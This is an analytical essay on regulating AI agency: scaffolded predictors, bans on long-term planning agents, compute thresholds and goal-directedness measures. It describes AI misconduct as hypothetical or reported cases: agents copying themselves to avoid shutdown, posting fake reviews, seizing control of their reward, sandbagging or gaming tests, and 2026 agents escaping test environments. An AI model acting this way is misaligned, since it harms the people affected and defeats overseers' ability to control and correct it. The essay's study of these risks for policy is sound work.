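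3. *The tools.* The program gets access to the shop's email, prices and advertising account. It no longer tells the user what to do, because it can do it.

In symbols, the program chooses

action = the a that maximizes P(goal | a, record so far)

The model has not changed, but the whole system can now work without being told the method, acts without a person, pursues a goal and can plan for a month. It therefore scores about as high as system B on all four of Chan's properties.

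It can also produce harmful subgoals. Suppose the Predictor gives a 31% chance of success for cutting prices, 44% for emailing old customers and 52% for posting fake reviews. All three estimates are honest, and the program posts the fake reviews. If the shop's hosting company is about to shut the program down, copying it to another server might score higher still. The preference for these actions comes from the instruction to pick the highest number, not from the Predictor.

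If the shop owner types in a list of four legal actions, the program can't do anything very surprising, but it can if another model generates the list. This wouldn't be hard to arrange. Bengio and colleagues note that one can train a network to generate concrete answers from the Predictor's probabilities, and a cheap chatbot could suggest actions too.

The designers recognize these problems. The 2025 paper warns that someone could, on purpose or by accident, repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do and have a scaffold carry it out. It also says that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even if training involved no reward. The 2026 paper's safety proof does not cover agents built on the Predictor.

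### How far the developer can prevent it

The guardrail would stop the dangerous uses as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers and every question passes through the guardrail. If the designers had listed fraud as a harm, the guardrail would withhold the probability for the fake reviews, and the program would email the old customers instead. But the guardrail is part of the scaffold, the same layer of software as the shop owner's loop, so someone with a copy of the model could run it without the guardrail. Publishing the model or having it stolen would therefore remove the protection.

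A second reply is that an agent of this kind is still better than today's agents. Bengio and colleagues want any agency to sit in explicit code, with criteria that people have audited. An inspector could open the shop owner's program and read the goal, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside a language model. That is a real advantage, but if another model proposes the actions, the inspector won't find subgoals such as fake reviews in the code.

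*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a direction of LawZero's current research. The 2025 paper had already suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails on, would be a good starting point for safer agents. So even the inventors of Scientist AI see non-agentic AI partly as a component for agents. A legal exemption for non-agentic AI would have to specify what happens when somebody builds it into an agent.

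### Auto-GPT and the case against tools

Something like the conversion of D has already happened. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answers messages. About two weeks later, a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, published Auto-GPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a few goals typed in by a user. Someone soon gave it the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but made no progress toward its goal.

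Auto-GPT shows that an outsider can quickly turn a model into an agent without changing the model, though the agent may work poorly. Later agents improved partly because developers gave the models what Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, calls "agentic training", in which a model learns by trial and error to use software and deal with people in order to finish tasks. Nobody has tested how well a Predictor would work as an agent. It would have had no such training, so it might be clumsy. But a program that chooses actions by their chance of success needs good predictions above all, and LawZero is trying to build a system that makes them.

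In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for overlooking what he called tool AI. He thought that developers could build very powerful AI as tools instead of agents, and that this would be both safer and more natural. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

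His comparison also shows how little separates a tool from an agent. Both find the action that scores best on some measure. The tool then displays that action, while the agent carries it out, and a programmer can turn one into the other by changing that last step.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that tools would lose out to agents, for two reasons. The first, much like Bengio's point about competition, is that a business that lets the system act will beat one that pays a person to approve every step. The second is that agents are also better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and what to compute next will learn more than one that just takes the data it is given. On this view, people who want the best predictions will end up building agents too.

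The economic argument has held up well, as the market for agents in 2026 shows. It is a reason to expect people to evade a ban, but not a reason against having one, since laws often forbid profitable things. Gwern's second argument, about thinking, is harder to judge. Scientist AI would choose what to think about. One component, the Explainer, would propose statements that might help with a question, and another, the Predictor, would evaluate them. Training would reward the system for explaining fixed data better, never for the results it gets in the world. It could also propose the experiments that would best separate competing theories, and leave people to run them. If this works, the argument loses much of its force, because a system can direct its own reasoning without directing anything else. Predicting the shapes of proteins, one of AI's biggest successes in science, didn't take an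 agent, but most companies want AI for work that does, such as answering email.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way to do without a general agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. His proposal, comprehensive AI services, consists of many systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. Developing new services is itself a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system pursuing its own goals in the world. Some services could still be agents, as long as their tasks stayed narrow.

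Much of today's AI industry looks like this, and the idea suits a regulator because it is easier to check that a translation service only translates than to check whether it has goals. But a service that writes plans, one that carries out steps and one that checks the results together make up system E. Each service may do a narrow task and finish in a minute, while the group works on something broad for weeks. Drexler himself doubted that there is a clear line between safe services and unsafe general agents. LawZero's proof doesn't rule out this problem either, since it covers only one Predictor and leaves groups of them for future work.

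A rule can work without a natural boundary. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, but speed limits work because the police can measure speed and everyone agrees on which car is being measured. Before a rule can be applied to AI services, somebody has to decide which of them count as one system.

### What a rule must cover besides the model

A rule based only on the model can't separate system D as a question-answerer from the agent the shop owner built from it, because both use the same model. The rule also has trouble with system B, because the scaffold, not the model, runs the commands. If "non-agentic" means "has no tools of its own", nearly every model in use would qualify, including those that attacked outsiders in 2026.

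A rule could reasonably cover how a developer trained a model, because agentic training is most of the work of building an agent, even if the model ships without a scaffold. Otherwise, the rule would have to cover the software around the model: whether it feeds results back into the next question, what record it keeps, which actions it can take without a person, and who or what draws up the options. Whether the law should hold the model's developer or whoever wrote the surrounding software responsible is a separate question.

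Even those conditions can cover harmless programs. A spam filter runs in a loop, relies on a model's probabilities, learns from the messages its user marks as not spam, and moves email without anyone's approval. It is harmless because it can only deliver a message or put it in the spam folder. The shop owner's program becomes worrying when its list of actions is open-ended, so a rule based on loops and tools, without regard to the range of actions, would also restrict the spam filter.

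The obedient user is an even harder case. If the shop owner deletes the program and goes back to carrying out each top-scoring suggestion by hand, no software is left to regulate. A law could hardly forbid people from taking advice, so it would have to accept that version of D and rely on the person being slower than a program and perhaps refusing to write the fake reviews.

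## Banning systems that plan over long horizons

A rule could avoid part of this difficulty if it were based on how far ahead a system plans, regardless of its tools. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed such a rule in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, eleven months after Bengio's blog posts. They want governments to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to strictly control the resources for building them. They define these agents more carefully than Bengio's posts did, and they have a good reason for not leaving the decision to safety tests. The weak point is the word "sufficiently", because the only specific measure of capability they offer is training compute.

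### Plans, goals, preferences and horizons

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time.

A plan is a series of actions, and a written list of them counts as one. The system doesn't have to carry out the plan, so a developer can't escape the ban by removing the system's tools. The goal can be almost anything people give the system, including a high score in training.

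Preference is harder to identify. A chess program's preference is easy to see because the program scores possible lines of play and picks the best. A language model often outputs one plan without listing others, but if its developer rewarded successful plans in training, the model became more likely to produce better plans, which amounts to a preference. A law that required an explicit comparison would miss most language models, but counting any trained tendency toward plans that work might extend the law to a model that gives good career advice.

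"Long" is not given a number, and it could refer to how long the agent runs, how long a person would need for the same task, or how far into the future results count toward the goal. The definition uses the last of these. A program that runs for a minute to choose pension investments therefore has a horizon of decades, while a thermostat can run for years and respond only to the current temperature.

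Reinforcement learning programs often contain a discount factor, γ, which comes close to being a horizon. It makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. But a step can be one token or one day, and developers can leave discounting out altogether, so an inspector couldn't simply read the horizon from the code.

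Many harmless systems meet the definition, such as a program that schedules a railway's repairs over ten years. Cohen relies on the capability condition to exempt them. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a Washington policy group, he said his concern was agents that could escape human control. He added that some long-term planners would be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make them.

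### How reward could lead to a fight over control

Cohen's main argument is about agents that learn from reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter explain it using the example of a box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

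1. The agent's past rewards fit two theories equally well: reward follows the number on the box, or reward follows the number in front of the camera.
2. A capable agent tests the theories by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so only the camera theory survives.
3. From then on, the agent can get the most reward by keeping a 1 in front of the camera. Anyone who might take the paper away is a threat.
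4. The risk of interruption never falls to zero, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce it. It therefore competes with people for energy, and people lose if it is capable enough.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the formal version of this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They conclude that no observation can refute the theory that what satisfied the designers was the reward itself being sent.

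The argument depends on several assumptions that Cohen lists in the interview. The agent has to form theories at least as well as people do, gather information when doing so is worthwhile, and not rule out in advance that tampering would benefit it. It must also be able to experiment with its own reward without giving up much, and taking control must be possible.

This fills part of the gap in Bengio's argument about subgoals by showing when an agent would gain more by resisting people. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 a day by honest work. Seizing control of its reward would take 30 days, during which it earns nothing, and would then bring in 1 a day, with a 10% chance that people stop it and it gets nothing. Over 90 days, honest work earns 72 and seizing control earns 54 on average. Over a year, honest work earns 292 and seizing control about 302. If the chance of failure is 20%,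 seizing control never earns more, however far ahead the agent plans. The danger in this example requires both a long horizon and a high chance of success, which matches the two conditions in the proposed ban.

"Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents," a *Science* paper by Michael Cohen and four coauthors, extends the argument from reward to long-term goals in general, since people can also interrupt an agent's pursuit of those. Planning over a shorter horizon would weaken the agent's incentive to prevent this, and Cohen has designed a "myopic" agent that ignores everything after its current episode.

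The most doubtful assumption is that an agent trained with reward will pursue reward. People also learn from pleasure and pain, but many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them pleasant experiences. Cohen accepts this, and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He expects artificial agents to differ because training favours those that look for any way to get reward. That is plausible for a very capable learner, but the 2026 incidents don't confirm it, since the investigators found no sign of an agent protecting itself.

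### Why safety tests can't settle the matter

Regulators normally let a company sell a product that has passed its safety tests. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI at Berkeley, explains why this might not work for agents that plan over long horizons. Testers want to know whether an agent would escape human control if it could. An agent given a real opportunity might escape, but a capable agent given a fake one may recognise the test and behave well until its release.

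Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a way of tricking agents could work for years and lead to hundreds of papers, then fail on the first agent that saw through it. The results on earlier agents would not predict this failure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, describes a simpler problem, in which an agent could behave harmlessly until a certain date, by which time it would already be in use.

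Agents in 2026 recognise, or at least suspect, when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation in most of the hacking challenges and still attacked in many of them, so a test can reveal bad behaviour even in a suspicious agent. Failing a test is therefore good evidence against an agent, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour, and becomes weaker as agents get better at telling tests from reality.

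The dilemma applies to tests of behaviour. If researchers could reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't need to trick it. Cohen allows for this and would relax the ban once science offers a way to be confident that a long-term planner is safe. Until then, he wants the ban to cover building such agents, not just selling them. This makes sense because a company that built one to test it would already have created the danger.

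### Controls, exemptions and false positives

The *Science* proposal by Cohen and colleagues also includes mandatory reporting and production controls, both meant to prevent unlawful development. The reports would have to cover training as well as finished products, because whether a system meets the definition depends on what its developer trained it to do.

In the interview, Cohen said a government could start by writing the definition into law, listing the abilities that would let an agent escape human control, and estimating the resources and training methods needed to produce those abilities. It would then forbid developers to build long-term planners with that much computing power. To stop other countries from building them, it could restrict exports of the hardware or negotiate treaties and check compliance.

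*The Closing Window* (2026) describes possible controls on resources that would limit training compute, keep large groups of AI chips only in monitored data centres, and closely track new chips. These controls are easier to apply than the definition because they don't depend on what a system does, but for the same reason they would also stop a very large model that only predicted the weather.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He accepts that predicting what a person will write next may take more than human ability, because the text depends on everything the writer knew. But the model outputs only what a person might have written, so improving it makes its behaviour more human rather than making its plans superhuman. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the people it imitates, and treats this as the basic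 problem with the method. The exemption would protect a fairly safe kind of AI, but one of limited use to a company that wants superhuman research.

Pure imitation is less safe than Cohen suggests. He accepts a group of imitators because it would resemble an organisation of people, but ten thousand imitations of a skilled hacker, working day and night, could do enormous damage even if none were better than the original.

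He also accepts that the ban would stop some safe systems. He doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous ones, and thinks it is too dangerous for governments to wait until someone does. This is reasonable if the worst case is human extinction and the argument about reward is roughly right. Someone who doubts that argument will give more weight to the certain loss of useful systems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, takes the call for a ban seriously but only advises developers to use great caution.

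### Whether today's models are long-term planners

Developers first train a language model to imitate human text, then train this base model further with reinforcement learning. In September 2024 Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid". He thought the models of that time were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitation.

Such a hybrid doesn't qualify for an exemption that covers only pure imitation. Its developer might reply that it stays close to the base model, because developers commonly add a penalty during reinforcement learning:

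score = reward − β × difference from the base model

where β sets how much the difference counts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this may not hold an advanced agent back. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't be sure what a person would never do, so it gives even strange behaviour a small probability, especially if the behaviour is simple. Reinforcement learning can then make that behaviour routine. They prove for an idealised imitator that, once something unprecedented happens, an agent can earn almost the maximum reward while staying within a modest limit on the difference. More training data raises the safe limit only extremely slowly.

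They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher chatting with a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped how far the agent could depart from the base model over a whole conversation. The higher cap, 20 units on a logarithmic scale, let the agent adopt behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 485 million conversations. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies half the maximum score. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and preferred the base model's teacher 89% of the time.

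The experiment undermines the claim that a model is safe because it started as an imitator and has changed little since. This holds even though a silent teacher is harmless and the researchers say current systems are too weak to show exactly the failure they predict.

Cohen's judgement that the reinforcement learning was weak is also two years old. Rewarding a chatbot for single replies does little to train it to plan ahead. Developers now train agents on long chains of tool calls, and the best agents finish some tasks that take a person a week. Such agents meet the definition if "long" means days, but probably not if it means years. Whether they are "sufficiently capable" is a separate question. The agents in the 2026 incidents got out of their test environments, but none kept control of anything for long.

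### Training compute as a measure of danger

The *Science* paper calls a system "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. Osogami notes that the only specific measure the paper suggests is training compute. Cohen calls that measure crude, and in the interview he guessed that a safe level was somewhere between "10 to the 20 something" FLOP and perhaps 10 to the 30-something. Limits of 10^25 and 10^30 both fall within that range but differ by a factor of 100,000, so it hardly narrows down which models would be illegal.

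Training compute does have the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable settings in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, has 405 billion settings, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

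The EU already uses such a limit, though not for a ban. The AI Act's text as of July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit. Companies with designated models must assess risks, test the models, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

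A presumption that companies can challenge works well for duties like these. With a ban, a company would challenge the presumption by showing that its model did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. But MIRI, a research institute that favours international limits on AI, points out that tests mainly establish the minimum a system can do. A capable agent might also do badly on purpose. A ban that companies cannot challenge avoids this problem but stops more harmless systems.

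A fixed compute limit also goes out of date. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the limit as algorithms and hardware improve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The July text still sets the limit at 10^25. As training methods improve, developers can also get the same ability with less compute, so the limit covers more and more ordinary models while some dangerous ones may fall below it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling training compute an "imperfect proxy".

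Another feature of the EU rules would create a serious loophole in a ban on long-term planners. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training that turns an imitator into a long-term planner could use much less than that. When the starting model was large, a ban would have to cover any reinforcement learning on long tasks, however little compute it used.

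### Ability gained while the system runs

Osogami's main objection is that agents increasingly gain ability by using more computation when they run, which training compute doesn't measure. In tree search, for example, a program has the model propose several next steps, explores what might follow from each, and continues with the most promising. A simpler method is to let the model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent and a checker can recognise a correct answer, then

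P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, with no additional training compute. More attempts don't help if the chance of success on each one is zero. Training compute is therefore still useful to a regulator, but a small model that runs for a long time can be more capable than its training suggests.

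The obvious remedy is to limit inference compute as well. Osogami gives four reasons why this won't be enough:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. The growth depends on the method, the model and the difficulty of the task.
- Several people can run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing of one another. Each may stay under the limit, while the chance that one of the agents finds a harmful shortcut grows with their number.
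- It isn't clear where one run ends. An agent can save its results, and another can use them weeks later.
- An agent can learn from its own reasoning. Once a long search finds a good series of steps, the developer can train the model to produce the whole series at once, and the next run needs hardly any computation.

Efficient models also do more with each operation, so the same limit would be generous for one model and strict for another. A law could settle where a run ends by counting all the operations a customer uses in a month, but then a bank whose chatbot answers a million simple questions would look more dangerous than an agent working on one long plan. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent takes alone.

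Enforcement would be harder too. *The Closing Window* predicts that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run them. Running a large model may not require a conspicuous data centre, as training one does.

### Systems A, B and D

System B, the coding agent, is the clearest candidate for the ban. It produces plans, and its developer trained it to prefer those that finish the job. It works for hours on tasks that might take a person days. Training its model probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, so B would be illegal if lawmakers counted days as a long horizon and used the EU's compute threshold. B would stay legal if they defined a long horizon as years or set the threshold at 10^30 FLOP.

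System A, the chatbot with memory, would be legal if its developer had trained it only to give good replies. But many chatbots run on the same models as coding agents. The ban applies to building the algorithm, so if B's model is illegal, A can't use it either, even though A only answers questions.

Whether the ban covers system D depends on which model answers the questions. If it is B's model without tools, the ban still applies, because the definition requires a system to make plans but not to act on them. This improves on rules based on whether a system has tools, and it makes the obedient user less of a problem. If the model is LawZero's Predictor, it falls outside the definition, because it estimates how likely each plan is to succeed without preferring any of them.

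The shop owner's loop adds the preference, so it comes close to meeting the definition if the shop owner's one-month deadline counts as long. The loop itself used no training compute. To cover it, a regulator would have to attribute the Predictor's training compute to the shop owner, even though the shop owner trained nothing and LawZero built no planner.

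## Testing a system for agency and for the reach of its goals

Training compute became the measure for long-term planners because it is easy to count. A direct measure of agency would suit a regulator better because it could cover a whole system, including a loop like the shop owner's that used no training compute. Researchers have proposed several since 2022. These work in toy worlds a few squares wide, and some have given interesting results on language models, but none produces a number that a law could set as a limit.

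### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as if someone had planned it, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

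Suppose an engineer applies the test to a thermostat that switches a heater on below 20 degrees.

1. The engineer writes down the thermostat's policy: on below 20, off above.
2. The engineer replaces the heater with a cooler on the same switch, so that "on" now makes the room colder.
3. After a few days, the engineer writes down the policy again.

At 18 degrees the thermostat still switches the device on, even though the device now cools the room, so the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because its policy is the same as before. A "learning" thermostat, which tries both settings and keeps whichever brings the room closer to 20, would learn to switch the device on above 20 and off below, so it counts as an agent.

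Kenton and colleagues add that even the ordinary thermostat is an agent if its designers are counted as part of the system, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, they say a finished machine learning program whose settings no longer change is generally not an agent, but the program together with its training process is. A regulator who tested only the finished program might therefore find no agency in it, even if training had made it very good at pursuing a goal.

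Language models are harder to classify. Their settings are fixed after training, but they respond to new text. If someone tells system B, the coding agent, that the "copy" command now deletes files, it will probably stop using the command. Under the definition, an engineer could say that B's policy changed, because B acts differently after being told, or that B is the same fixed function from text to text and has only received different text.

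The test gives the right answer for system C, the invoice script, which would go on sending invoices even if they made customers pay less. But the learning thermostat passes too, so a ban on everything that passes would cover many harmless devices. The experiments can also take a lot of work, because the engineer has to change the ways a system's actions affect the world, one at a time, and let the system adjust after each change. That is easy in a simulation but very hard for an agent that works in a real office. The experiments are also possible only after training, and a company needs to know before it starts whether it may build the system.

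### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a scale called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like Dung, they ask whether assuming that a system has goals helps predict what it does, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. MEG measures how much it helps:

MEG = average of [log P(action, if the system pursues the goal) − log P(action, if it chooses at random)], added up over all its decisions

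The prediction allows for mistakes. For each level of success, the predicted behaviour is the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, and MEG uses the level whose prediction best fits the system's behaviour.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on one side and nothing on the other, and walks toward the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who predicts its moves by tossing a coin gives each move a probability of one half, for an average log of −0.69. Someone who assumes that it wants the cheese but errs one time in five does better:

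0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score 0.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simple programs in a world of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made more of the programs' moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, which makes sense because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

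A legal limit on MEG would have several problems. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so under a limit of 100, a system that made 100 perfect two-way choices would be legal with a score of 69, while the fallible mouse would exceed the limit after about 520 choices. Dividing by the number of decisions would solve that problem, but the choice of goal is harder to fix. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score if its "goal" is defined as taking those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very informative to score a language model on the text it outputs. The tester has to name some outcome in the world instead, and the score will be misleadingly low if the tester doesn't think of the outcome that matters. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which nobody can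 do when that environment is the internet.

They prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. An inspector could therefore find evidence of a ten-year goal without waiting ten years. But the theorem doesn't help the inspector tell that goal from one that ends tomorrow, which a ban on long-term planners would require.

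### Where the observer draws the line

The person who runs any of these tests has to make choices, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test can avoid this. They use a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They say an observer must make some prior choice to decide whether a system meets each of these four conditions, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

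An observer could draw a thermostat's boundary around the switch alone or include the heater. The thermostat's goal is just as unclear, because even a broken one that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting to do so, and a rock rolling downhill can be described as wanting to reach the bottom. Observers need some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change, which is what the two engineers disagreed about in the case of B.

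The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave the formal definition and proof for later. It is convincing within those limits, but it doesn't rule out a law based on measured agency. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and traffic law measures it relative to the road. A law on agency would likewise have to fix the boundary, for example by treating system E as one agent or as several, and Abel and colleagues don't offer a principle for choosing it.

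### What measurements of language models have found

The most practical measure for language models separates effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Researchers gave models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high and asked for the tallest possible tower of two. Models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. To estimate ability, the researchers tested the steps separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of one block. If random towers average 15.0 cm, a model using all its ability would average 16.8 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its score is its actual gain over random divided by the gain at full ability,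 which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built the towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

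Measuring the share of its ability that a model uses is a good way to find out whether it is holding back effort, but a bad basis for a ban. A weak model that does its best scores 1, while a highly capable one that uses half its ability scores 0.5, even though the capable one could do far more damage. Customers also want agents that make full use of their ability.

Measures that don't correct for ability have a different problem, which is that a system can score lower because the task is harder, even if it is no less committed to the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way through grids with walls. It made a best possible move 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide, but only 79% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. The researchers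 trained a classifier to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map.

In one version, the grid also contained a key but no door for it to open, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. A tester who knew only the goal in the prompt would have missed this second influence on the model's behavior.

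A model's persistence in pursuing a goal depends heavily on circumstances. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund, while a stream of messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. All except GPT-4o-mini, an older model, kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from that goal. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently across the tests. A tester could therefore get a high or low persistence score for the same model by changing the earlier part of its record.

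The scaffold (the control software around the model) also matters, because it can produce much of what looks like the model's persistence. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until an outside program had confirmed a given number of valid results. On one kind of task, agents never finished with a standard scaffold, but they finished 25 to 50% of the time with one that tracked the remaining work.

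### Narrow goals and broad ones

A system can score high for agency without having a dangerous goal. The commenter who asked for a clearer guideline than Bengio's in 2023 proposed looking at the scope of a system's goals instead. A narrow goal covers only a short period and a small part of the world. For example, a translation program can aim to translate the text in front of it without aiming to get better at future translations. Drexler's AI services would have narrow goals like this.

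Testing the reach of a system's goals is broader than limiting its planning horizon, because it considers how much of the world a goal covers as well as how much time. The commenter compared a system that only predicts bond prices ten years ahead with one that maximises a company's profit this quarter. The profit maximiser has reasons to interfere with staff, customers, competitors and regulators before the quarter ends, yet a horizon rule would treat the bond predictor as riskier.

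Scope is easiest to judge in a model that answers one question and keeps nothing, because it only applies what it learned in training to the input. Memory makes scope harder to judge. A chatbot needs the earlier part of a conversation to be useful, and whatever it carries from one answer to the next could include a plan. Bengio and colleagues say that a goal-directed system needs some persistent state to keep track of what it has chosen to pursue, and System A already has such a state. A law couldn't simply limit the amount of memory, because a one-line note such as "continue moving the money" can carry a long-term goal, and an archive of a million old emails may carry none.

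To test the scope of a system's goals, the commenter suggested giving the developer's code to a standard AI model and asking it a fixed list of questions, such as how much weight the new system gives to events weeks or years away. A safe system would get approval quickly. The commenter put the chance of a useful version arriving in time at 25%, and worried that developers might fool the evaluator. Today's models read code far better than those of 2023, so the evaluator's competence is less of an obstacle. The larger obstacle is that a language model's goals, if it has any, aren't written in its code.

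### Myopic agents

Another approach is to build agents with short-lived goals, like Cohen's myopic agent, which counts only the rewards in its current episode, such as one conversation or one working day. The agent in the earlier example needed 30 days to seize control of its reward. An agent with one-day episodes would never try, because it would give up today's reward and get nothing in return. A ban on all agents would needlessly cover this kind, which is one of the commenter's objections to using the adaptation test as a legal definition.

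A regulator could find the length of an episode in the training code, but that wouldn't establish how far into the future the agent's goals reach. Suppose a company trains a hundred sales agents on one-day episodes and keeps the one whose customers spent the most over a year. The company has then selected for long-term results, even though the reward formula doesn't include them.

Kenton and colleagues describe a subtler case. Other researchers had proposed keeping a recommendation system from pushing users toward extreme views by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. This removes the incentive to change the user only if the model doesn't depend on how users react to recommendations. If the company built the model from past click data, as is common, the system can still adapt to how its recommendations change people, so the inspector would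 have to know how the company made every component.

Nor does a short episode prevent harm during the episode. Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project in the course of a single exercise.

### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

Attainable utility preservation tries to limit an agent's effects on the world instead of its time horizon. Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that gains power becomes better able to achieve many goals it doesn't have. The method penalises such changes. In simplified form,

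score(a) = R(a) − λ × average over i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a. Q_i(a) is how well the agent could pursue another goal i after taking that action, Q_i(nothing) is how well it could pursue that goal after doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent is penalized as much for losing abilities as for gaining them, so it also has a reason not to break things. In small grid worlds, the method reduced side effects even when the researchers picked the other goals at random.

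Suppose the shop owner's program can either email old customers or copy itself to another server. Emailing has a reward of 0.44 and changes the program's ability to achieve other goals by 0.02 on average. Copying has a reward of 0.60 but changes that ability by 0.30, mainly because the program would become hard to switch off. With λ = 1, emailing scores 0.42 and copying scores 0.30, so the program sends the emails. With λ = 0.5, emailing scores 0.43 and copying scores 0.45, so the program copies itself.

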